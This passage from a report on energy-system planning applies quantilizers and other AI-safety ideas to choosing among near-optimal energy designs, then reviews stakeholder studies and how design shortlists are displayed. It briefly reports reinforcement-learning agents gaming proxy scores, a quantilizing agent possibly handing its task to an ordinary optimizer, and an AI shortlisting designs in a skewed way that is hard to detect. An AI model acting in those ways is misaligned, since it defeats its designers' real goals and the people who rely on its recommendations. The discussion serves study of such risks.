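They also require a specification that can be fully satisfied, so that the system has no reason to push further. A cost cap meets this condition, since plans that cost 0.1% extra and 1.9% extra both pass a 2% cap. But the cap doesn't determine which passing plan to build. If the planner then maximizes something else, such as wind capacity, it is optimizing as hard as before, whereas drawing a passing plan at random avoids this.

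The verifier's proof covers only what the world model contains. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution. A planning model with one weather year and merged regions doesn't meet this standard even for reliable electricity supply. Requiring a plan to work in many weather years, as the intersection method does, comes closer to meeting it.

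Harm that nobody has written down is a harder problem. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications, level 3 is hand-written rules for a few limited properties, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. The constraints of an energy model are roughly at level 3. A planner could add a proxy for a missing harm, such as using the distance from turbines to homes to represent public opposition. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. For example, a solver might put every turbine one meter beyond the required distance.

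A verifier can rule out plans that break a written rule, and a quantilizer limits how much choosing among the remaining plans can increase harm that the rules don't cover.

### The average price of a uniform draw

Suppose a planner maps the near-optimal space for n properties of interest, picks a point from it uniformly at random, and builds the cheapest design with those property values. The extra cost can't exceed the cost slack, ε, and its average is somewhat lower, with a limit that follows from geometry. The limits below apply to linear planning models and come from calculation, not experiments with real models.

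Let v(z) be the least system cost of a design with totals z, and let z* be the totals of the least-cost design. Hajikazemi and Steinke point out that v is convex, so the cost of a blend is at most the blend of the costs. Take any point in the near-optimal space and move it toward z* until only a fraction t of the distance remains. The cost is then at most (1 + tε)C*. Doing this to every point shrinks the whole space by the factor t, and the shrunken copy fits inside the space for the smaller slack tε. Shrinking a shape by t in n dimensions multiplies its volume by tⁿ, so

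P(extra cost ≤ tε) ≥ tⁿ

To get the average, add up the chance of exceeding each level of extra cost s between 0 and ε:

average extra cost ≤ ∫₀^ε [1 − (s/ε)ⁿ] ds = ε × n/(n + 1)

On average, a uniform draw costs at most half the slack with one property, two-thirds with two, and eight-ninths with eight.

In the two-source country with 2% slack, the limit for two properties is 1.33%, or €67 million a year. The actual average equals this limit because cost rises linearly across the triangle. Half of the extra cost comes from using solar instead of wind, and the other half from electricity that nobody uses, since most points in the triangle produce more than 100 TWh. If the planner draws only the amount of solar and lets the solver choose the cheapest amount of wind, no electricity is wasted and the average falls to 1%, or €50 million a year, which is the limit for one property.

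For eight properties and a 5% slack, the combination that Hajikazemi and Steinke mapped, the limit on the average extra cost is 4.4%. On a system that costs €246 billion a year, like Neumann and Brown's Europe without emissions, that is about €11 billion a year. Spending the whole slack would cost €12.3 billion, so averaging lowers the limit only slightly. With many properties, most of the volume of the near-optimal space lies near its surface, and much of that surface consists of designs at the cost cap.

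The straight-line rise is the worst case. If the cost surface were a bowl, with extra cost growing as the square of the distance from the optimum, the average would be ε × n/(n + 2). For eight properties and 5% slack, that is 4%, or just under €10 billion, which is still close to the full slack. Real cost surfaces are probably closer to a bowl than to a cone near the optimum, because their ranges widen fastest at small slacks.

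If prices fall as more is built, this limit on the average no longer applies, but the slack still limits the cost of each draw as long as the planner calculates each plan's real cost.

### A wide space can be a small share of the options

The harm guarantee needs a base distribution, and a planner might take all designs within 20% of the least cost, with every part of that space equally likely. By the shrinking argument, designs within a slack of c make up at least (c/20%)ⁿ of this base. A quantilizer keeps a fixed fraction q, so its most expensive plan costs at most

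20% × q^(1/n)

more than the least-cost plan. The table gives this limit for a 1% quantilizer, along with the smallest share of the base that could lie within 2% of the least cost:

| Properties of interest | Most a 1% quantilizer can pay | Share of the base within 2% of least cost, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 11.2% | 1 in 100 million |

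The average cost of the draw is again n/(n + 1) times the maximum. For two properties it is at most 1.3%, and for eight at most 10%, or about €25 billion a year on the European system. The same quantilizer, with the same harm guarantee, can therefore cost several times as much if the planner tracks more properties.

A planner who insists on a 2% cap instead gets a weaker guarantee. With eight properties, a uniform draw under that cap might be a quantilizer with q as small as 1 in 100 million. If one in 10,000 plans in the base has a disastrous flaw, then with that q the harm bound on the chance of drawing such a plan is 10,000, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

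At worst, designs within 2% slack make up one in 100 million of those within 20% slack. If the cost surface were a smooth bowl, the share would be one in 10,000. The share can be small even when the space looks wide. If each of the eight ranges were half as wide at 2% slack as at 20%, and the two spaces had the same shape, the smaller space would have only 1/256 of the volume of the larger one. The wide ranges in published studies therefore don't show that cheap designs are a large part of what could be built.

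Choosing a narrower base helps only if the planner has separate evidence that its plans are acceptably safe. If the base contains only designs within 4% of the least cost, those within 2% make up at least 1/256 of it, so the guarantee relative to that base is much stronger. But the narrower base may be only 1/390,625 of the original one, and multiplying 256 by 390,625 gives 100 million again.

### Choosing q

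A smaller q makes the plan cheaper and the harm limit looser. To compare them, suppose that hidden harm can be expressed in money and that it averages 0.01% of system cost in the base, or about €25 million a year for Europe. With the same 20% base, the limits are:

| Fraction kept, q | Average extra cost, 2 properties | Average extra cost, 8 properties | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3% | 17.8% | 0.01% |
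| 10% | 4.2% | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10% |

Of the four, the 1% quantilizer has the lowest guaranteed limit on combined cost and harm, at 2.3% with two properties and 11% with eight. With eight properties, going from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit on cost by 2.5 points but raises the limit on harm by 9 points. *Embedded Agency* describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

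The planner would also have to know the size of the hidden harm. That harm is by definition absent from the model, so the 0.01% figure can't be calculated from the model. If the true figure were ten times higher, the 1% quantilizer's limit on harm would be 10% of system cost, and a planner should keep a larger share of the base. *Embedded Agency* raises this objection to quantilizers in general, asking how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

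### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so a quantilizer with a dangerous base can be dangerous too. A planner could choose among several base distributions, each with a different weakness.

A uniform distribution over a mapped space is easy to compute and publish, but it gives no reason to think that an average plan is safe, because it includes combinations that no engineer would propose. The distribution also depends on how the modeler lists the properties, as the example of rooftop solar and solar farms showed.

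After a uniform draw sets the totals, a solver still chooses everything else by minimizing cost, so it may put every turbine on the windiest hills. The guarantee covers those placements only if the base includes the same solver step, and in that case the base also includes any harm the placements cause. A planner who is as worried about location as about the technology mix would also have to randomize locations, and each property added to the draw weakens the guarantee or raises the cost.

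Another option is to draw prices and other inputs at random, find the least-cost design for each set, and use those designs as the base. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues warn that such designs may not represent the original model's near-optimal space and may even fall outside it. Each design is also fully optimized for its inputs. In the two-source country, random prices for wind and solar would almost always produce all wind or all solar.

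Past plans reflect knowledge that nobody wrote into a model, such as which valleys to leave alone. Carey's version of the guarantee assumes that the example plans reflect whatever the designer leaves out of the score, so that their average hidden harm is small. Past energy plans only partly meet this assumption, since many caused air pollution that the planners ignored.

There are also too few past plans. With 50 plans of equal weight, the smallest possible q is 2%, which means copying the cheapest one. Britain's actual path from 1990 to 2014 cost 9–23% more than the optimum, so perhaps none of the 50 would cost within 5% of the optimum. A quantilizer also never picks a plan that has zero probability in the base distribution, so a base made of coal-era plans couldn't produce a system without emissions.

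A generative model trained on human plans could propose new ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes the simplest method, which is to sample several outputs and return the best. With N samples, this has nearly the same harm guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, because a plan must be sampled to be returned, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability.

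The post argues that picking the best of many samples achieves little. With 100 samples, it takes 100 times the computation but narrows the choice by only a factor of 100, or about 6.6 yes-or-no decisions. For energy plans, the model would also have to calculate the cost of each sample. Hajikazemi and Steinke's European model takes roughly three minutes per solve, so 100 samples would take about five hours. At that speed, finding a plan that occurs once in 100 million samples would take about 570 years on one machine.

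The post also notes that as q shrinks, the model's outputs become less typical of what a careful person would write, so both the formal guarantee and the informal reasons for trust weaken. One reader replied that quantilizing is meant to be safer than an optimizer, not safer than the generative model itself, and that an unsafe training distribution is the more serious problem. That problem could easily arise in energy planning, because a model trained on published studies would probably reproduce many least-cost designs, along with any loopholes they exploit.

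### A random draw, a central point or an extreme

A planner who doesn't want the cheapest plan could also pick an MGA extreme, such as the design with the most solar, or the average of all the designs in the space. For the two-source country with 2% slack, the table gives the chance that each method picks a bad plan under three possible problems that the model misses. In the first, the grid becomes unstable with more than 45 TWh of solar. In the second, the country runs short on calm nights with less than 5 TWh of solar. In the third, a site that the country needs only for plans with 15 to 20 TWh of solar turns out to be unusable.

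| How the planner chooses | Over 45 TWh fails | Under 5 TWh fails | 15–20 TWh fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cost | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MGA search in a random direction | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of the whole space | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform draw | 1% | 19% | 13% |

The uniform draw always runs some risk but is never certain to fail. Its chance of failure equals the share of the space where the problem occurs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. The agent chooses at random among ways of acting that lead to situations with an observed reward of at least δ. If m situations meet this threshold and c of them are corrupt, with a true reward of zero, the agent's average true reward is at least δ(1 − c/m).

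If problems were scattered across the space without any pattern, a random plan would be no safer on average than a fixed one. Drawing at random helps when problems are more likely among the designs that optimizers select, and these include MGA extremes. Each design that a typical MGA search returns is the hard optimum of some objective, so maximizing wind power can exploit a gap in the model just as minimizing cost can. Extremes also tend to spend the whole budget, which is 2% in the two-source country, while a uniform draw spends 1.33% on average.

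Picking an extreme design at random from an MGA list doesn't solve this. In the two-source country, it makes plans with more than 45 TWh of solar 50 times more likely than a uniform draw would.

Because cost is convex, the average plan costs no more than a random draw does on average. The same holds for any convex hidden harm, such as pollution that rises in proportion to capacity. Engineers can also study one plan in depth, and two teams with the same map would reach the same answer. But the harm guarantee doesn't cover the average plan. In a continuous space, any single plan has a base probability of zero, so choosing it with certainty exceeds every finite multiple of that probability. Carey proves that such rules can do unlimited harm in the worst case.

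There is also more than one way to define the center. In the two-source country, the average plan has 17 TWh of solar, but the center of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle has less than 1 TWh. The triangle is so thin that this circle fits only at its blunt end. Grochowicz and colleagues used this second kind of center.

### Experiments outside energy

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the system differs from what the designer wants. In one, a car should reach a finish line beyond a hill, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the score rewards it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He used recordings of people performing the tasks as the base distributions, with 901 for the car,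 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize the score, did badly on the designer's true goal in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better on every task. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly did better than a system that imitated the recordings, but larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

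The theory guarantees a good result only for pinball, where trapping the ball can only reduce the true score, but the quantilizer did best on hopping. Carey notes two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The systems had only samples from the base distribution, and they learned only an approximation of its best fraction.

None of these tasks resembles choosing an energy system, and the studies of near-optimal energy designs only map the space or sample from it. The benefit of quantilizing energy plans and the cost limits are therefore theoretical.

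### Objections

An energy minister could reasonably refuse to pay up to €11 billion a year to choose a plan by lottery. If the model left out nothing important, the money would be wasted. The draw is worthwhile only if the hidden harm of the least-cost plan probably exceeds that of a typical near-optimal plan by more than the draw costs. Carey's analysis supports the minister in one situation, when people can put a firm limit on the worst hidden loss but hidden benefits have no limit. Either optimizing or copying the base then gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. For example, if engineers could show that no plan has more than €5 billion a year of hidden harm, the least-cost plan would guarantee a total loss of at most €5 billion a year.

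People may also dislike a plan chosen at random. Planners could instead draw five plans and let a committee choose one. By the same argument as for generative models, this raises the harm limit by a factor of at most five, and actual harm should be well below that limit if the committee notices problems missing from the model. A planner who privately redraws until a favorite comes up weakens the guarantee in the same way, but nobody else would know by how much. Publishing the base distribution, the fraction q and the source of randomness before the draw would prevent this.

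Energy planning involves many decisions, since governments revise their plans every few years and neighboring countries plan separately. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose three countries each separately draw a plan from a base in which one plan in 100 relies on imports during calm weeks. The chance that all three rely on imports, leaving nobody with power to sell, is one in a million. If each country uses a 10% quantilizer and the plans that rely on imports are cheap, each country's chance of drawing one can rise tenfold, to 1 in 10. The chance that all three do so then rises 1,000-fold, to 1 in 1,000.

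When the harm from each decision is independent of the others, the harms add up and the original factor of 1/q still holds. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions under such an independence assumption and gives an efficient way to compute the best policy. The assumption often fails for power systems because they share weather and power lines. Planning the whole continent in a single draw would avoid the problem, but the draw would be more expensive because it requires more properties of interest.

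Another objection applies to AI systems that can act on their own. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents, so it might hand the whole task to an ordinary optimizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That reply is weaker for energy planning because human planners routinely use optimizers. A base distribution that copies how people plan would include running a least-cost model and building what it recommends.

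## How should near-optimal alternatives be shown to the people who decide?

Planners who don't want to leave the choice to a solver or a lottery can show people several near-optimal designs and let them pick one. But a search can return hundreds of designs, and decision-makers usually ask for something simple. At Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, Bergup and colleagues generated 691 designs for the energy supply of a single campus. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than seven working days. A person or a program therefore has to shorten the list first, and that step can largely determine the outcome.

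### A few different designs

Brill's group, which developed Hop, Skip, Jump, also found experimental evidence that people and computers make better decisions together when the people see a few designs that differ from one another than when the designs are all alike (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990, *MGA*). Planners often get similar designs from a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs slightly and solve the model again.

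The two-source country shows why variety might help. Suppose officials know that the country runs short of power on calm nights if it has less than 5 TWh of solar, but the model leaves this out. If they see five plans with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 TWh of solar, every plan fails, so their knowledge doesn't help them choose. If the five plans are spread evenly from 0 to 50 TWh, only the plan with no solar fails.

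The experimental result supports showing people different designs, but not hundreds of them. Lombardi and colleagues note that the earliest MGA experiments used simple problems, so the benefit could be smaller for a plan with dozens of technologies and regions.

### Sixteen people and one campus

Researchers have tried MGA twice with people at the Bochum campus, which has 37,600 students and 6,500 employees and aims to eliminate its emissions by 2045. *Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply* (Esser, 2024) gives uncertainty about decision-makers' values and preferences as one reason for using the method there.

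According to Finke and colleagues, Esser's team met with stakeholders to define the problem, then exchanged data with them while building and checking the model. The team presented the least-cost result, chose the slack and the variables that should differ, and came back with the alternatives. In the presentation, they sorted the heating technologies into must-haves and choices at 1% extra cost and compared five separate designs. A final workshop produced a procedure that other sites could reuse. But Bergup and colleagues report that the participants found the full set of designs hard to interpret.

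Bergup's team started from what people cared about instead. They individually interviewed 16 people, including university managers, students, staff, energy experts, and representatives of utility companies, a climate group and the state agency that owns the buildings. From the answers they drew up 11 measures, such as running costs, exposure to price swings, and the number of truck deliveries to the campus. For most measures, they grouped the technologies that raise the measure most and those that raise it least, then had the solver maximize and minimize each group. They used five levels of slack, from 1% to 30%. For several measures, including investment cost and the space needed on campus, this gave a wider range of results than varying one technology at a time.

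Twelve of the 16 people came back for a second interview, and two of them answered together, which left 11 sets of preferences. The utility companies took no part in this round. The researchers asked how much each improvement mattered and whether a very good score on one measure could make up for a bad score on another. Most participants did not accept full compensation of this kind, so the team replaced the ordinary weighted average with this formula:

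V = (Σ wⱼvⱼ^γ)^(1/γ)

Here vⱼ is the design's score on measure j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight a participant gives that measure. With γ = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted average, and a smaller γ penalizes low scores more. The team used γ = 0.2. Suppose two measures have equal weight, and one design scores 1 and 0.1 while another scores 0.5 on both. The first design ranks higher under the ordinary average, by 0.55 to 0.50, but lower with γ = 0.2, by 0.36 to 0.50. The choice of γ can therefore change which designs rank highest.

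### Did the participants agree?

No design was in the top 10% for all 11 sets of preferences. The least-cost design ranked between about 50th and 200th and was in the top 10% for only three sets, even though most participants gave economic performance the most weight. Participants' jobs didn't explain their disagreements. One participant cared most about low investment costs, which favored biomethane boilers. Two others wanted protection from price swings, which favored pellet boilers over electric heat pumps.

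The participants agreed much more about parts of the system. Every design in every participant's top 10% used the deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data center at full capacity, although neither was a must-have across the 691 designs. Keeping only the top-ranked designs also narrowed the ranges for four heating and cooling technologies by more than 65%. A planner could commit to the geothermal plant early and settle the boilers later.

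The rankings depend on which designs were in the pool. Many of the 691 are extremes, and some are identical because different groups of technologies sometimes led to the same search. Several designs also scored almost equally well for each participant, so a difference of 100 places may reflect a small difference in score. The researchers interviewed people separately, so the study shows how far apart they started but not whether they would converge. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop to discuss the disagreements.

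The study also gives only indirect evidence of how much extra cost people accept. Participants' rankings imply that they would pay more than the minimum for other benefits, but the interviews covered weights and trade-offs, not a maximum budget. Bergup and colleagues took their 30% limit from Trutnevyte and describe it as generally accepted. That description has a narrow basis, because her main evidence was a hindcast of one country, Britain, where the real path cost at most 23% more than the least-cost one.

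Oskar Vågerö and colleagues also ran a pilot in which real stakeholders explored a large set of designs with an interactive tool. According to Bergup and colleagues, the researchers chose the measures themselves and inferred the stakeholders' preferences mainly from the designs the stakeholders selected. A review by Lombardi and colleagues cites the pilot as support for the usual slack of 2% to 20%. Three of the seven people who wrote the review also worked on the pilot, so the two aren't independent.

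### Feeding preferences back into the search

A first set of designs may contain few that people like. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use people's choices to guide a second search:

1. Generate a first set of designs and ask people to choose their favorites.
2. Compare the capacities in each favorite with the average across the set. Treat anything at least 15% above the average as wanted, and anything at least 15% below it as unwanted.
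3. Search again under the same cost cap. The solver builds more of what is wanted and less of what is unwanted, while still looking for new locations, as in SPORES.
4. Show people the new set.

Lombardi and Pfenninger tested this on a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal with 10% slack, using simulated preferences instead of real participants. The five preferences were for low energy imports, wind farms spread across regions, little new infrastructure, little infrastructure that needs central planning, and little hydrogen. They considered these plausible based on interviews in Portugal. For each preference, the program picked a favorite at random from the 10% of designs that satisfied it best.

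They then scored every design on all five preferences with equal weights and counted those within 25% of the best score. About 1% of the 260 original designs (roughly 3) and about 18% of the 270 guided ones (roughly 49) met this threshold. From each group, they picked the design that spread its wind farms best. Both had about 20 GW of onshore wind, but the original design had most of it in two regions, while the guided one spread it much more evenly.

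The test used the same five preferences to guide the search and to score the results, so the improvement partly reflects the test's design. Even so, the guided set contained fewer designs with little new infrastructure than the original, because pushing some capacities to their limits adds equipment. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% reduced this problem but left fewer designs that avoid centrally planned infrastructure.

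The second step can also get people's preferences wrong. The favorite used to represent a preference for spread-out wind farms also happened to have little onshore wind and a lot of offshore wind, so the program treated onshore wind as unwanted. A person who wanted the same number of turbines in more places would have received designs with fewer turbines on land. Modelers don't need to know why anyone chose a design, which is convenient but makes this kind of mistake hard to notice. The guided set is also less varied, so it may not contain the designs that would reveal the mistake. Showing people the original designs alongside the guided ones would reduce this risk.

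### What each display hides

Once a set of designs exists, researchers can present it in several ways, and each leaves something out:

| Display | What people see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | The lowest and highest value of each property | Which values can occur together |
| Must-haves and choices | What all the designs share | How the optional parts depend on one another |
| Clusters | One example from each group of similar designs | The variety within a group |
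| Decision tree | What one choice requires of the rest of the system | Any choice the tree doesn't ask about |
| Sliders or filters on a list | The designs that meet a request | Designs that the search didn't return |
| Live blending | New designs on request | Designs beyond the known extremes |

Sliders can prevent the misreading of ranges that Lau and colleagues also warn about, because they show how fixing one value narrows the others. In the two-source country with 2% slack, wind can range from 50 to 102 TWh, but once someone sets solar to 30 TWh, wind has to be between 70 and 70.8 TWh. Whoever moves the first slider makes nearly the whole decision, and a display of only the two original ranges would not show this.

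Sliders that filter a fixed list of plans have the opposite problem. Suppose the list for that country contains only the three corners of the near-optimal space, which have 0, 0 and 50 TWh of solar. An official who asks for plans with between 20 and 30 TWh will see none and may conclude that none exist, although a plan with 25 TWh costs only 1% extra. The same thing could happen in the online dashboard that Pickering and colleagues built for their European designs, where users filter by nine measures and see maps of the results.

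Another way to shorten a list is to keep the designs that differ most from one another. This gives people the variety that Brill's group recommended, but it also favors extremes. In the two-source country, the two most different plans are the even split and the all-wind plan that wastes 2 TWh, so a shortlist of two would include a plan nobody should want.

Live blending, which averages known designs to make new ones in seconds or less, avoids the empty screen. Lau and colleagues propose that a utility could use it in talks with local groups, but they do not report a trial. An environmental group could ask for the plan that puts the fewest wind and solar sites on prime farmland within the budget. A climate group could limit new gas plants and see how the rest of the system changes. The two groups could then add the gas limit to the farmland search and see how much each request limits the other.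 Lau and colleagues also say that interactive displays need more research, and that people's stated preferences can differ from those their choices reveal and can change as they learn more.

### A ladder with five levels

Lombardi and colleagues propose five levels at which a planning study can use alternatives. They took the idea partly from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give the public in a decision.

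| Level | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Say that other designs may cost nearly the same, and consider whether they would change the conclusions |
| 2 | Check any claim that a technology is essential or unnecessary by minimizing or maximizing it within a budget |
| 3 | Show how much technologies, locations and timing can vary |
| 4 | Map the near-optimal space for a few properties and compare designs on concerns such as land use |
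| 5 | Work with policymakers, companies and citizens to extend the search and settle on a plan |

Level 1 takes a paragraph of writing but doesn't tell readers how much could change. Level 2 takes little more work. One search runs in about 6.5 hours in Neumann and Brown's European model, so a team could test a claim overnight. In the two-source country, a single search would be enough to correct the minister's conclusion, drawn from an all-wind plan, that solar was useless. For level 3, Lombardi and colleagues ask researchers to state the slack clearly and, ideally, to repeat the work with smaller and larger values.

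At level 5, people's input first widens the search and then narrows it. Formal scoring like Bochum's comes at the end, to find the designs that best match a shared set of preferences. Lombardi and colleagues add that modelers need help from specialists in public participation to do this well.

The evidence is weakest for the top level. Anyone with the model can repeat the calculations behind levels 2 to 4, but the claim that designing plans with stakeholders leads to agreement rests on a few pilots. Lombardi and colleagues ask for larger and more varied field trials. They note that governments and grid operators use planning models to decide on investments, but the stakeholder work they cite comes from research projects. The second Bochum study did include the university's managers and the owner of its buildings, who have authority over a site, though not over a national grid.

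### Who controls the shortlist?

The person who sets the slack can remove an option without arguing against it. In the two-source country, the plan with 25 TWh of solar lets the north and the south each cover their own demand, and it costs 1% more than the cheapest plan. A chair who sets the slack at 0.9% excludes that plan, and the people deciding never have to discuss fairness between regions.

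Choosing the properties has a similar effect. Several people in Bochum said that reliability was important, but the researchers hadn't modeled it, so it couldn't affect any design's score. Participants also suggested using waste heat from a nearby sewage plant and adding a heat store, which the researchers left out of the model for lack of data. A measure that is included can also be wrong for some people. The researchers counted a more diverse energy supply as better, but one participant gave it no weight, because running more kinds of equipment would take more staff.

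An AI system that recommends five designs out of hundreds would have the same influence as a person who does so. It might be more persuasive, because few people would check the designs it left out. Each of the five could be a real design with accurate figures and a cost under the cap, so checking them one by one would not reveal a skewed selection. If the system also learned from people's choices, as in the Portuguese method, an early mistake about their preferences could affect everything it showed them afterwards. None of these trials tested an AI system in this role.

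Reviewers can check a shortlist by comparing it with the full range of near-optimal plans. Suppose a ministry or its software presents three plans for the two-source country, with 0, 5 and 10 TWh of solar. Two searches, one minimizing and one maximizing solar under the 2% cap, give a range of 0 to 50 TWh, so the shortlist covers only a fifth of it. Reviewers should choose the properties for this check themselves before they see the shortlist. The check would reveal that all three plans put their turbines on the same hills only if a reviewer had included location.
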